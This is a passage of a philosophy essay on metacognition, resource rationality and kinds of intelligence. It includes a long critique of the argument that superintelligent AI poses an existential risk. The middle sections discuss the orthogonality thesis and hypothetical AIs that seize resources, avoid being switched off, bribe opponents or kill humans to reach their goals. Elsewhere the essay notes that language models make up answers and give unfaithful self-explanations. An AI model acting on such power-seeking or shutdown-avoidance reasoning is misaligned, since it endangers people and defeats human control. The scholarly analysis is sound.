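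If thinking took no time or effort, an expected-utility maximiser would never have a reason to stop. Good proved in 1967 that she can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, since she can always choose as she would have done without it. Griffiths makes a similar point about subgoals. An agent with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal, so breaking a big task into smaller ones isn't essential to intelligence, even though people do it habitually. Computers have found ways to solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, and the solutions fill a huge table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods have stages, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet.

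If this is right, metacognition is useful only to agents with limited computation. A defender of the instrumental view can agree that every real agent needs it while denying that it is anything more than good management of limited resources.

Treating a thought like a piece of evidence, however, fits poorly with probability theory. Suppose the forager has 17 baskets with 23 nuts in each and wonders whether she has more than 400. What she knows implies that she has 391, so the usual rules of probability require her to be certain that the answer is no. Yet she may reasonably be unsure before she multiplies. An agent who obeyed those rules perfectly would never gain anything from arithmetic, so the value of a computation matters only to agents who fall short of the standard from which the theory started.

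### Do people plan as the theory predicts?

Psychologists working in this tradition used mouse clicks to represent the steps of planning, because they couldn't observe a person's thoughts directly. In the first of four online experiments, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each place the spider could reach hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a place to see its number if they had already uncovered a place leading to it, but they had to wait three seconds after each click. They could stop clicking and move whenever they liked, and they earned a cent for every two points.

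The researchers computed the best clicking strategy for a given cost per click. They compared it with random clicking, with a planner that looks only one click ahead, and with 48 rule-based models. Each rule-based model used one of three search orders and any combination of four shortcuts, such as stopping as soon as a route is good enough. The search orders were breadth-first, which checks all the nearest places before any farther ones, depth-first, which follows one route to its end, and best-first, which looks next at whichever route seems most promising so far.

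In this web the optimal strategy is close to best-first search. Participants made 81.5 per cent of their clicks on a route that was currently the most promising, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. They earned about 0.9 points a round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and about 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model predicted the group's clicks better than its rivals, but it was the best model for only 45 of the 95 individuals. Some version of best-first search was best for 41.

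That result alone can't show whether people adapt their planning or just prefer best-first search, so a second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses were. When these were at the start of each route, the optimal strategy resembled breadth-first search, and when at the end, it resembled depth-first search. People's clicks changed in the same way. In a third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and many of those who knew that the biggest numbers were at the end started there and worked backwards. This is hard to explain if people have one fixed habit of planning.

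Participants also departed from the model by strongly preferring to start with near places even where middle ones were equally informative. Across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted behaviour better than the rule-based models in seven of eight environments, but in a road-trip task it did so only after the researchers added a bias towards considering steps in order. Unlike someone deciding whether to change careers, participants worked on small problems, could see on the screen what they would otherwise have had to remember, and had a lot of practice with immediate feedback.

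Other experiments count more clearly against the theory. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and want to earn as many points per second as possible, they could follow a known optimal rule for when to stop looking. Lieder and Griffiths report that people look for longer than this rule prescribes. This is surprising because psychologists have more often criticised people for deciding too quickly.

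A defender might reply that mistakes are more unpleasant than the model assumes, or that stopping takes effort. Such replies are legitimate up to a point, because the method Lieder and Griffiths recommend includes revising the assumptions about the mind's limits when predictions fail. But anyone who can freely invent mental burdens can make any behaviour optimal, just as an observer could make sense of Ann's trades by inventing a new preference for every hour. The theory is testable only where researchers have independent evidence of the burdens. The click experiments did well on this point because the main burden was a delay that the researchers had set, although they still had to estimate from the clicks how much each person minded it.

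### Deciding how to decide how to decide

To find out that recalling the harvest is worth 1.5 units, the forager has to work out the expected utility of choosing now, imagine each thing she might remember, and decide what she would do in each case. This is more work than comparing the patches. Before starting, she should presumably ask whether it is worth the trouble, and answering that question also takes time. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people in daily life do stop at some point, and that the difficulty is to explain why it is rational to stop there. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, attributes the regress to trying to include cognitive limits in models of rational decision.

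The higher-level problem can be far harder than the original one. The spider's web has only 17 places, including the start, but by the researchers' count, the problem of which number to uncover next has over four billion possible states. The researchers solved it with a computer, but participants could not have worked out the optimal strategy themselves before making their first click.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to work it out. They contrast their theory with the economist George Stigler's 1961 model, in which shoppers weigh the time they spend comparing prices against the money they save. Stigler's shoppers have to solve this problem themselves, whereas in Lieder and Griffiths's theory, evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have mostly solved the problem of how to think by the time a person needs the answer. The forager may simply have a habit of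 thinking harder when the patches seem about equally good, which she can follow without calculating or deciding whether to calculate.

This reply stops the regress, but it also changes the view. The view is now that people's habits of thought are roughly those a maximiser would have given them, not that people decide how to think by maximising expected utility. Of the three claims about intelligence, this drops the process claim and keeps a version of the norm, which now applies to ways of thinking instead of single choices. The reply also answers Lin's question, though some will find the answer unsatisfying. It is rational for the forager to stop where the best policy available to her would stop, whether or not she could say why.

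How much the reply explains depends on how good the inherited and learned policies are. Natural selection favours habits that leave descendants, which may not be the habits that best serve what a person wants. Learning requires feedback, which may come late or never. Neither can prepare anyone in detail for a really new problem. Lieder and Griffiths claim only that a solution is already in place for most decisions. Since adaptation is also limited, they expect that even a resource-rational mind may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics", and say more research is needed on how people select strategies.

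The click experiments leave the same gap. Participants came close to the optimal strategy within a short session, on a task that none of their ancestors had faced, and the researchers didn't know how they had learned so fast. Participants don't seem to have looked only one click ahead, as Russell and Wefald had suggested for programs, because a model that did so earned fewer points and predicted people's clicks badly.

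Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, describes meta-reflection as the capacity to keep making the best use of one's resources by changing strategy when one's own limits change. A stock of good habits wouldn't provide this capacity. For example, a forager with a fever might notice that she can't trust her memory today and go to patch B, or ask her sister. Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm, as opposed to merely behaving in line with it. If so, the resource-rational framework applies to more of ethics than one might expect. But meta-reflection is always relative to some aim, so it can show how firmly an agent holds to an aim without showing which aims the agent should have.

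### Where the strategies come from

Resource rationality defines the rational strategy as the best one in a set. In Lieder and Griffiths' formula, this is the set of heuristics that a given brain can execute, and the researcher who builds a model has to specify what it contains. "Can execute" is ambiguous. If the set includes every strategy a brain could carry out if taught, then it included long division even before the method was invented, since nearly any adult could learn it, and people then were irrational not to use it. If the set includes only strategies a person already has, the theory explains how she chooses among them but not how anyone acquires a new one.

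Defenders can partly answer this by starting from a few elementary operations, such as recalling a fact or comparing two numbers, and letting a computer search for the combination that makes the best trade-off. Lieder, Griffiths and others have developed methods that discover strategies automatically in this way. In the spider's web, for instance, the elementary operation is uncovering one number, and the calculation produces best-first search without anyone proposing it.

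The search still needs operations to combine and a problem to apply them to. The researchers drew the web, fixed the possible rewards and explained both to the participants. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to notice which things are worth uncovering, and whether expected-utility theory can help with that is a separate question. People also get many of their strategies from others, as when a beginner with a Rubik's cube reads the booklet. Griffiths can fit borrowed strategies into his picture because he regards teaching, language and institutions as ways round the limits of a single brain. But the forager can borrow only what others have invented, and her own trade-offs between effort and accuracy don't explain which strategies those are.

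### Problems that don't come with numbers

Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition matters most where nobody can optimise. They call such problems intractable, for several reasons. A problem may be too big to compute. The process behind it may keep changing, depend on tiny differences at the start, or lie far outside anyone's experience. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list. Finally, the goals may be unclear, because the values at stake have no common scale or because the outcome would change what the person wants.

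In one of their examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, asks a junior colleague for advice because he knows more about a patient's history. In another, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and thinks about what might have caused it. In a third, Willa's children are fighting over money, and she tells them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Daphne, Ron and Willa all have plenty of rules of thumb, but such rules conflict. Someone who believes both "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" can't use them to decide whether to wait.

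On this account, people use wise metacognition to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense. They do this partly through what Johnson and colleagues call perspectival metacognition, which includes admitting what one doesn't know, deferring to those who know more, and balancing different people's interests. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this from checking one's memory or arithmetic, where there is a right answer to check against.

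A resource-rational theorist can accept much of this. Daphne's question to her colleague takes five minutes and may change the treatment, so it has the same kind of value as the forager's recollection. Simon and his successors designed their theories specifically for problems that are too big to compute. Changing or unfamiliar conditions are harder to account for, but Lieder and Griffiths partly allow for them by asking which heuristic is best given what a person has been able to learn about her environment. Johnson and colleagues themselves say that human metacognition serves largely to economise on scarce mental resources.

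The two accounts differ when the formula's entries are missing. If Ron can't list what might happen, he has no outcomes to average over. If Willa has no common scale for fairness and affection, the utility of thinking about them for another hour is undefined, and thinking faster wouldn't help. The defender can insist that Willa's final decision reveals how she weighed the two, but if that weighting exists only after the decision, she couldn't have used it to decide how long to deliberate.

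Intellectual humility raises a related difficulty. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, considers the proposal that a humble person never gives a coherent hypothesis a probability of zero. Greco objects that only an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence could follow this rule, while humility is usually thought to involve appreciating one's limits. The forager with her 17 baskets, for example, should admit that she might be wrong about the total, even though "more than 400" isn't a coherent possibility.

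Johnson and colleagues make a good case that some metacognition isn't expected-utility maximisation, but they say less about what it is instead, and they offer no replacement for the formula. Daphne could follow the advice to seek other perspectives and still not know how many colleagues to consult. Johnson and colleagues expect human raters to judge how wise a piece of reasoning is. That may be reasonable, but it means their account can't yet predict what a wise person will do in the way the optimal model predicted clicks.

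### Self-monitoring in language models

Johnson and colleagues also claim that current AI systems are particularly weak at wise metacognition, and they suspect that this weakness underlies many of the systems' other failures. The evidence they cite on language models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, is mixed. In experiments based on neurofeedback, models given information about their own internal activity could monitor and control some of it. Models could also sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step had gone in the right direction. Some could decide during a search when to stop.

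However, models often made up an answer when they should have said they didn't know. They had trouble recognising their own goals and abilities and how strong their evidence was. Their explanations of how they had reached an answer often didn't match the process that produced it.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than Johnson and colleagues make. Three of the four works they cite for the failures of self-knowledge date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models of that time. More importantly, most tests of metacognition in AI measure calibration, which is whether a model that reports being 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't measure the balancing of perspectives they have in mind. They propose giving models the social dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, and scoring the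 reasoning as well as the answer. Until someone does this on a large scale, the claim that perspectival metacognition is the main weakness remains a conjecture.

The documented failures also don't favour the wisdom account over the resource-rational one. An agent needs good calibration to judge how much further thinking is worth. A model that is overconfident in its first answer will undervalue checking it, like a forager who is 0.95 sure of patch A when she should be 0.6 sure. Making up an answer is a mistake on both accounts.

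Byrd, in *Upon Reflection, Ep. 16*, describes how companies such as OpenAI automated the choice of model in late 2025, so that a user sends a prompt and the system determines whether to respond fast or slow. Byrd considers switching between intuition and reflection, according to one's goals, to be one key to intelligence in both people and machines. Choosing a model for a prompt is a decision about how much to compute, as in Russell and Wefald's programs. But it can work with only a guess at how hard the question is, which is easier than noticing halfway through an answer that the reasoning has gone wrong.

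## The view that general intelligence includes questioning the task and the goal

A system that decides how long to think about a prompt still works on the prompt the user typed. People can also decide that they have been answering the wrong question, or that their goal isn't worth achieving. Müller and Cannon count both abilities as part of general intelligence, and they think the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity confuses general intelligence with instrumental intelligence.

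### From superintelligence to extinction

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument from two premises. One is the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They illustrate it with a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, who pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good expected people would never need to invent anything again, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

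Losing control of a machine would not be a disaster if the machine aimed at what is good for us, so the argument also depends on the orthogonality thesis. This is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name "orthogonality" suggests a graph with intelligence and goals on axes at right angles, where nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Chess computers, for example, range from weak to unbeatable, but all have the same goal. Bostrom's examples of strange goals are counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. If a superintelligent AI could have almost any goal and nobody could control it, it might pursue one that leads to human extinction, deliberately or as a side effect.

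The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, which Müller and Cannon assume are paradoxical cases, such as a goal that requires the agent to become less intelligent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, on which nearly every pairing is possible in at least one. The argument for existential risk seems to require a version in between, because a dangerous pairing threatens us only if it could exist in a world like ours.

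*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a looser formulation, that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. If so, training a very capable system would not guarantee that it cares about human welfare. This modest claim is enough if the aim is only to show that there is a risk.

### One word, two meanings

Every bank employs a cashier, and the Thames has a bank on either side, but it doesn't follow that the Thames employs two cashiers. Müller and Cannon think the argument for existential risk goes wrong in the same way, though less obviously. When Bostrom defines superintelligence, he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. That is general intelligence, like ours but more of it. When he presents the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" for the capacity for instrumental reasoning. With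 the two senses marked, the argument becomes:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings but deny that the conclusion follows, even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence, and the other parts might restrict its goals.

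The argument would be valid if "intelligence" had the same meaning throughout, so they try each meaning in turn.

### General intelligence in both premises

If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that an agent with the full range of human abilities, at any level, could have any goal. Müller and Cannon object that such an agent could reflect on its goals and revise them. People do this when their goals conflict, and sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why she does it. Standard accounts of moral responsibility also assume that people can respond to moral reasons for and against their actions.

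A defender of the thesis might say that intelligent agents cannot or would not reflect on their goals, that they would never revise their goals as a result, or that they would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The word "sometimes" is a problem for this reply, because the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Some people give up a cruel goal after thinking about it, but others keep it after years of thought. Refuting the thesis would require showing that no superintelligent agent could reflect on such a goal and keep it. Müller and Cannon say that the thesis rules out any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's wording allows for an agent that reflects on its goal and keeps it. A weaker version of their point may still hold. If greater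 intelligence made agents much more likely to abandon terrible goals, the risk would be smaller even if the thesis were true.

Müller and Cannon also say that the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence. Häggström (2021) offers one in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that a utility maximiser would judge any proposed final goal by the goal it already has.

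Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would mean that reflection cannot find a better goal. They answer that people who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. If they accepted it, these people would also have to say that human extinction is bad only according to their own ethics.

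The other assumption is that an AI might realise its goal is wrong and not care. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon allow that insight without motivation may be possible, but they think the assumption needs a defence. They add that anyone who makes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This is puzzling, because if moral insight doesn't motivate, a very intelligent agent can have terrible goals, which is what the thesis claims. Bostrom notes that Hume's view would support the thesis, though he doesn't rely on it.

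### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other way to make the argument valid is to suppose that a machine could escape human control with instrumental intelligence alone. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games better than any human, and they are no threat. Müller and Cannon explain that an ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. They call the board the program's frame. More generally, a frame is the set of options, outcomes and considerations that an agent treats as relevant to a problem.

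The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tells a story about a chess computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. After improving itself for a while, it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if someone destroys it. It might then study its opponents' psychology to weaken their play, or conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that the computer becomes dangerous only when it considers actions other than chess moves. They regard the ability to do this as a mark of general intelligence, so they think the story gives the computer more than the instrumental intelligence it is supposed to have.

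They compare a foot soldier with the general of his army. The soldier has to find good ways to carry out his orders and survive, but his problem remains roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. If we say only that both are solving problems, we miss the difference between doing well within one frame and moving between several.

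Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can widen its frame would stop short of considering its own goals. They imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual picture, it can think of bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery. It can also work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that world domination or killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between what it can and can't think "seems to be arbitrary".

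They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both broad enough to make AI an existential threat and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. This conclusion concerns only one argument for existential risk, and they accept that another may be sound. They also accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

### Three abilities under one name

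Whether the line is arbitrary depends on which abilities an agent needs to cross it. Douglas Hofstadter, whom Müller and Cannon quote, wrote that intelligence can always "jump out of the task" and survey what it has done. An agent can do this in different ways. In his 2022 talk, Müller gives "Should I try to win this game of chess?" as an example of widening the frame and "Is winning important?" as an example of reflecting on goals. He counts both as metacognition. Resource-rational theorists also use "metacognition" for deciding how to think, so the word covers at least three abilities.

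| Ability | A question for the forager | A question for the Go program | What it would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to think | Is it worth recalling last season's harvest before I set out? | Should I search this line of play more deeply? | How a machine gets more out of its own reasoning |
| Widening the frame | Could I fish instead of visiting either patch? | Could I bribe my opponent? | How a machine built for one task becomes a threat outside it |
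| Evaluating final goals | Should I care as much about my neighbour's health as about my own? | Is winning worth pursuing? | Why a very intelligent machine might give up a terrible goal |

The singularity claim depends on the first two abilities in the table. A machine that improves itself has to find better ways of thinking, and one that escapes human control has to consider things that its designers left out of the task. Only the objection to the orthogonality thesis depends on evaluating final goals. So a defender can agree that instrumental intelligence has to include widening the frame to be dangerous, and still deny that it includes evaluating goals. Müller and Cannon need to show that an agent that can widen the frame will also be able to evaluate its final goals.

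Their own example of the general suggests otherwise. She gives up the battle to win the war, but winning the war was her goal from the start. She changes an instrumental goal, one she pursued only as a means to another. If she asked whether her country should be fighting at all, she would be evaluating a final goal, and she could be excellent at assessing a battlefield without ever asking this.

Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. This frame is wider than "beat the opponent", but the adult presumably wanted the child to have a good time before the game began, so she has remembered a goal rather than revised one. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller distinguishes working out which goals are relevant now, such as food or shelter, from asking which goals one should pursue. An agent that already wants both food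 and shelter can work out which is relevant now without doubting that either is worth having.

For AlphaGo+++, there is also a fairly natural line between thoughts that bear on its chances of winning and thoughts that don't. A program that wants only to win has a use for any thought of the first kind. That includes thoughts about being turned off, but not the thought that bribery is dishonourable, unless somebody would punish the program for it. But this line doesn't match the two lists. One supposedly inaccessible thought is that world domination may bring suffering and the violation of rights. The suffering at least is a matter of fact, and a program that plans to manage billions of people will need many such facts. Another supposedly inaccessible thought is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which a program might learn by losing money to a trader. "Stabbing people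 hurts them, so I should avoid it" combines a fact that the program needs for predicting what people will do with a norm that it doesn't need. The thoughts that remain beyond the line are about which ends are worth having, for example that some things matter more than winning at Go.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a present-day language model what it would do as a superintelligent system whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it would not give people tumours to speed up the research, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. This reply makes it hard to argue that AI systems can't form ethical thoughts, but it doesn't show that a system would act on them. The model also described a different goal from the one in the prompt. It may have sensibly reinterpreted a badly stated goal, or it may never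 have considered a system that really had only the stated goal.

### From a wider frame to different goals

Müller and Cannon come close to a better argument for the step they want to take when they mention a worry that superhuman instrumental ability would require understanding agents, their intentions and their ethical reflection. To bribe an opponent, AlphaGo+++ has to know what she values and that she might refuse on principle. To predict people over several years, it has to understand how they come to give up their goals. If it also has an accurate picture of itself, it knows that it too has a goal, and it then has all the concepts it needs to ask whether that goal is worth pursuing.

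The philosopher Totschnig similarly argues that an AI which develops a general understanding of the world, including itself, may well come to change its final goal. He disputes the standard conception of a rational agent, in which the agent has one final goal and everything else it aims at is a step towards that goal. In today's artificial agents, a utility function usually defines the final goal.

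But an agent that can question its goals may still lack a standard for judging them. The forager can weigh her morning's food against her neighbour's illness because she already cares about her neighbour. A program whose only goal is to win at Go has nothing to weigh against winning. A wide enough frame plausibly allows an agent to question its final goals, but Müller and Cannon don't show that it leads the agent to any particular answer, or to a better one.

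*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses evolution to connect intelligence with goals. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never neutral about ends. This is a reasonable point about organisms, and it explains why creatures with different needs notice different things. But it describes values shaping understanding, while the objection to the orthogonality thesis requires greater understanding to change values. The way intelligence evolved also doesn't settle what kinds of intelligence people could build.

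### Goals that matter to the agent

Even the question of whether a machine would revise its goals assumes that it has some. In the 2022 talk, Müller distinguishes real goals from as-if goals. When a self-driving car turns right at a traffic light, a chess computer selects a move, or a robot returns to its charging station, we naturally say that it has a goal. Müller describes such a goal as a setpoint that someone outside the system has defined, like the temperature on a thermostat. He alludes to Jacques de Vaucanson, who built a famous mechanical duck in the eighteenth century, to illustrate that something can look and quack like a duck without being one.

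On Müller's account, a real goal meets three conditions:

- It has subjective value for the agent.
- The agent aims for it.
- The agent is aware of it.

He adds that subjective value differs from a utility function. A machine could store the forager's table, with 10 for a full basket and 0 for an empty one, without minding whether it gets any food. The awareness condition separates goals from looser kinds of ends. A tree's roots grow towards water, which we may call their end, but the tree doesn't know about it. Müller allows that an agent's goals can also result from natural processes rather than choice, as the forager's desire for food does.

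This account requires more than representing a goal. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts instrumentalist approaches to agency, on which representing a goal means behaving in a certain pattern, with approaches that require real internal representations. A chess program that stores a description of checkmate and calculates with it might satisfy both. But if checkmate didn't matter to the program, it would still have only as-if goals by Müller's conditions, so finding the stored description wouldn't settle whether its goals are real. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller leaves open whether anything that isn't alive can have real goals.

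A machine with an as-if goal of making paperclips would be as dangerous as one that really had that goal. But the distinction between real and as-if goals does affect where the 2021 argument fails. Evaluating a goal, as opposed to resetting it, seems to require that something matters to the agent. If machines can't have real goals, they can't have general intelligence in Müller's sense either, and the singularity claim is false when "intelligence" means general intelligence. If they can have real goals, the objection to the orthogonality thesis can still be made, but with the difficulties already described.

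Normative metacognition is Müller's term for reflecting on which goals one should have. It is easy to confuse with having preferences about one's own preferences, an idea described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Müller gives the example of someone who likes meatballs and wants not to like them. If she wants this only because pork is bad for her heart, she is serving a goal she already has, her health, and an expected-utility maximiser could reason the same way. She engages in normative metacognition if she asks whether she ought to care about the pig.

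Müller considers such reflection compatible with rational choice. The basic question of ethics is "What should I do?", and he describes ethics as part of an advanced theory of rational choice. He also holds that systems which cannot reflect on their goals would not be moral agents. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the ability to reflect on goals is part of intelligence, because someone could be unfit to bear moral responsibility and still be very clever. A defender of the instrumental view can agree that normative metacognition is valuable but call it something else, such as wisdom. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but it is also about whether this kind of reflection does something that good means–ends reasoning cannot do.

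### Can performance succeed without intelligence?

Müller's duck raises a more general doubt about judging intelligence by results. In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis in philosophy, Guan argues that an agent can perform well without being intelligent at all. In one example, from the philosopher Philipp Koralus, a man in a persistent vegetative state owns a house in a neighbourhood where prices are soaring, and his wealth grows faster than a talented entrepreneur's. One can reply that the gain isn't his performance because he does nothing, so Guan replaces him with Mary, who is conscious but knows nothing about investment. She refuses to sell her house because she loves it, and she too does better than the entrepreneur.

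Guan contrasts this with another case. Peter must find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 cm. He has never heard of Pythagoras' theorem, so he draws the triangle carefully and measures 5 cm. This was intelligent, even though the theorem would have given him the answer in seconds. Peter doesn't count as intelligent if we require the best possible performance, but if we lower the standard until the entrepreneur passes, Mary passes too, because she outperformed him.

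The natural reply is to judge agents by many tasks instead of one. The man in the vegetative state fails at every other task, and Mary would soon ruin herself as a professional investor by holding on to whatever she loves. Legg and Hutter's definition already requires success in a wide range of environments, partly for this reason. Guan considers this the best reply, but gives one argument against small sets of tests and another against large ones.

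A small set of test questions can mislead. Soon after ChatGPT's release, people reported that it did well on IQ tests. But when Guan asked it whether "unreal", "street", "grasp", "unwind" and "wrong" are opposites of words beginning with R, its answer switched between yes and no as the wording and context changed. Developers have long since replaced that model, but any short test can mislead in the same way, which is a reason to test more widely, as the reply recommends.

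Guan argues that success across a large set of situations is not enough for intelligence, using a story about three people looking for food in a forest. Adam avoids a poisonous mushroom because he instinctively finds it disgusting. Chris eats it and vomits repeatedly, until he associates it strongly enough with being sick to avoid it. Betty is sick once, works out that the mushroom was probably the cause, and never eats it again. All three now avoid the mushroom, but according to Guan only Betty acts intelligently, because only she has learned about causes. Guan then argues that a "super-animal", a machine that learns only by association, as Chris does, would lack intelligence even if it performed as well as a person across a broad range of ordinary situations.

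The three foragers don't support this conclusion very well. They perform equally only if we consider this one mushroom and ignore how often Chris was ill. In a forest full of unfamiliar plants, Betty would do much better than Chris, and Adam would survive only as long as his instincts happened to be right. Testing them in a wide range of environments would therefore rank them as Guan's intuition does. The super-animal example avoids this problem only because Guan stipulates that the animal performs as well as we do. If "ordinary situations" excludes new ones, the range isn't very wide, and if it includes them, it is doubtful that association alone could produce such results. Someone who insists that it could is relying only on an intuition about what goes on inside the animal, much like the intuition about Ned Block's lookup table, which doesn't trouble Legg and Hutter.

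So the appeal to many environments deals with luck and probably with the super-animal. It doesn't deal with Müller and Cannon's general intelligence, because the rewards in Legg and Hutter's measure come from outside the agent. In a test that rewards only food, Betty's score drops if she decides halfway through that she has gathered enough and ought to look after her neighbour. Adding a thousand more environments of the same kind wouldn't change that.

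## The view that rationality is the wider notion and measured intelligence a part of it

Müller and Cannon treat instrumental rationality as one part of intelligence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich holds the reverse, that what intelligence tests measure is one component of rationality. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) note that critics of IQ tests usually complain about the neglect of empathy, motivation or social skills. This complaint leaves the impression that the tests do cover thinking, which Stanovich and West deny. They count both instrumental rationality and epistemic rationality (holding beliefs that fit the evidence) as parts of rationality. Standard IQ tests measure neither directly.

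### Three levels of mind

Many psychologists hold dual-process theories, which contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) presents a three-level version of these theories. The autonomous mind consists of the fast processes, such as recognising a face. Stanovich divides deliberate thinking between an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back an automatic response and keep an imagined alternative in mind while working on it. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, such as how much evidence she usually wants before deciding.

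A well-known puzzle involves all three levels. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 pence, but most people immediately think of 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. On Stanovich's account, "10 pence" comes from the autonomous mind. To reject it, a person needs the disposition to stop and check, which belongs to the reflective mind, and the ability to do the sum, which belongs to the algorithmic mind. The sum is easy, so people who get it wrong probably lack the disposition more often than the ability. When Shane Frederick gave the puzzle to students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, large numbers answered 10 pence.

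People taking an intelligence test know that they face hard problems and should do their best. Their scores therefore reflect what the algorithmic mind can do at full effort, not how often they make the effort. Some intelligence researchers agree about this. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a maximal capacity, as opposed to how a person typically behaves. They report a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and people's usual level of intellectual engagement. (A correlation is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when one rises in perfect step with the other.)

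Stanovich regards rationality as the wider notion because acting rationally requires the disposition to reflect as well as the capacity. In *Rational and Irrational Thought*, published in Scientific American, he explains that he coined "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

Dysrationalia can also come from a lack of knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* describes what Stanovich calls a "mindware gap", a lack of the rules and strategies people use to think rationally. Suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95 per cent. But among 1,000 people, the one who is infected will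 test positive, and so will about 50 of the 999 who are not, so the probability is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. Someone who has never learned to take account of how rare a disease is may think for a long time and still answer 95 per cent. Stanovich and West add that some mindware does harm. For example, learning astrology gives a clever person more ways to go wrong.

### The Allais choices

Some common choices violate expected-utility theory even though nobody has miscalculated. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In it, someone will draw one of 100 numbered lottery tickets at random. People choose first between gambles A and B, and then between C and D.

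| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, because it makes them millionaires for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

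No utility function fits both choices. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If a person prefers A to B and maximises expected utility, then

$$u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1)$$

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5)$$

If she also prefers D to C, then

$$0.90\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

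and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

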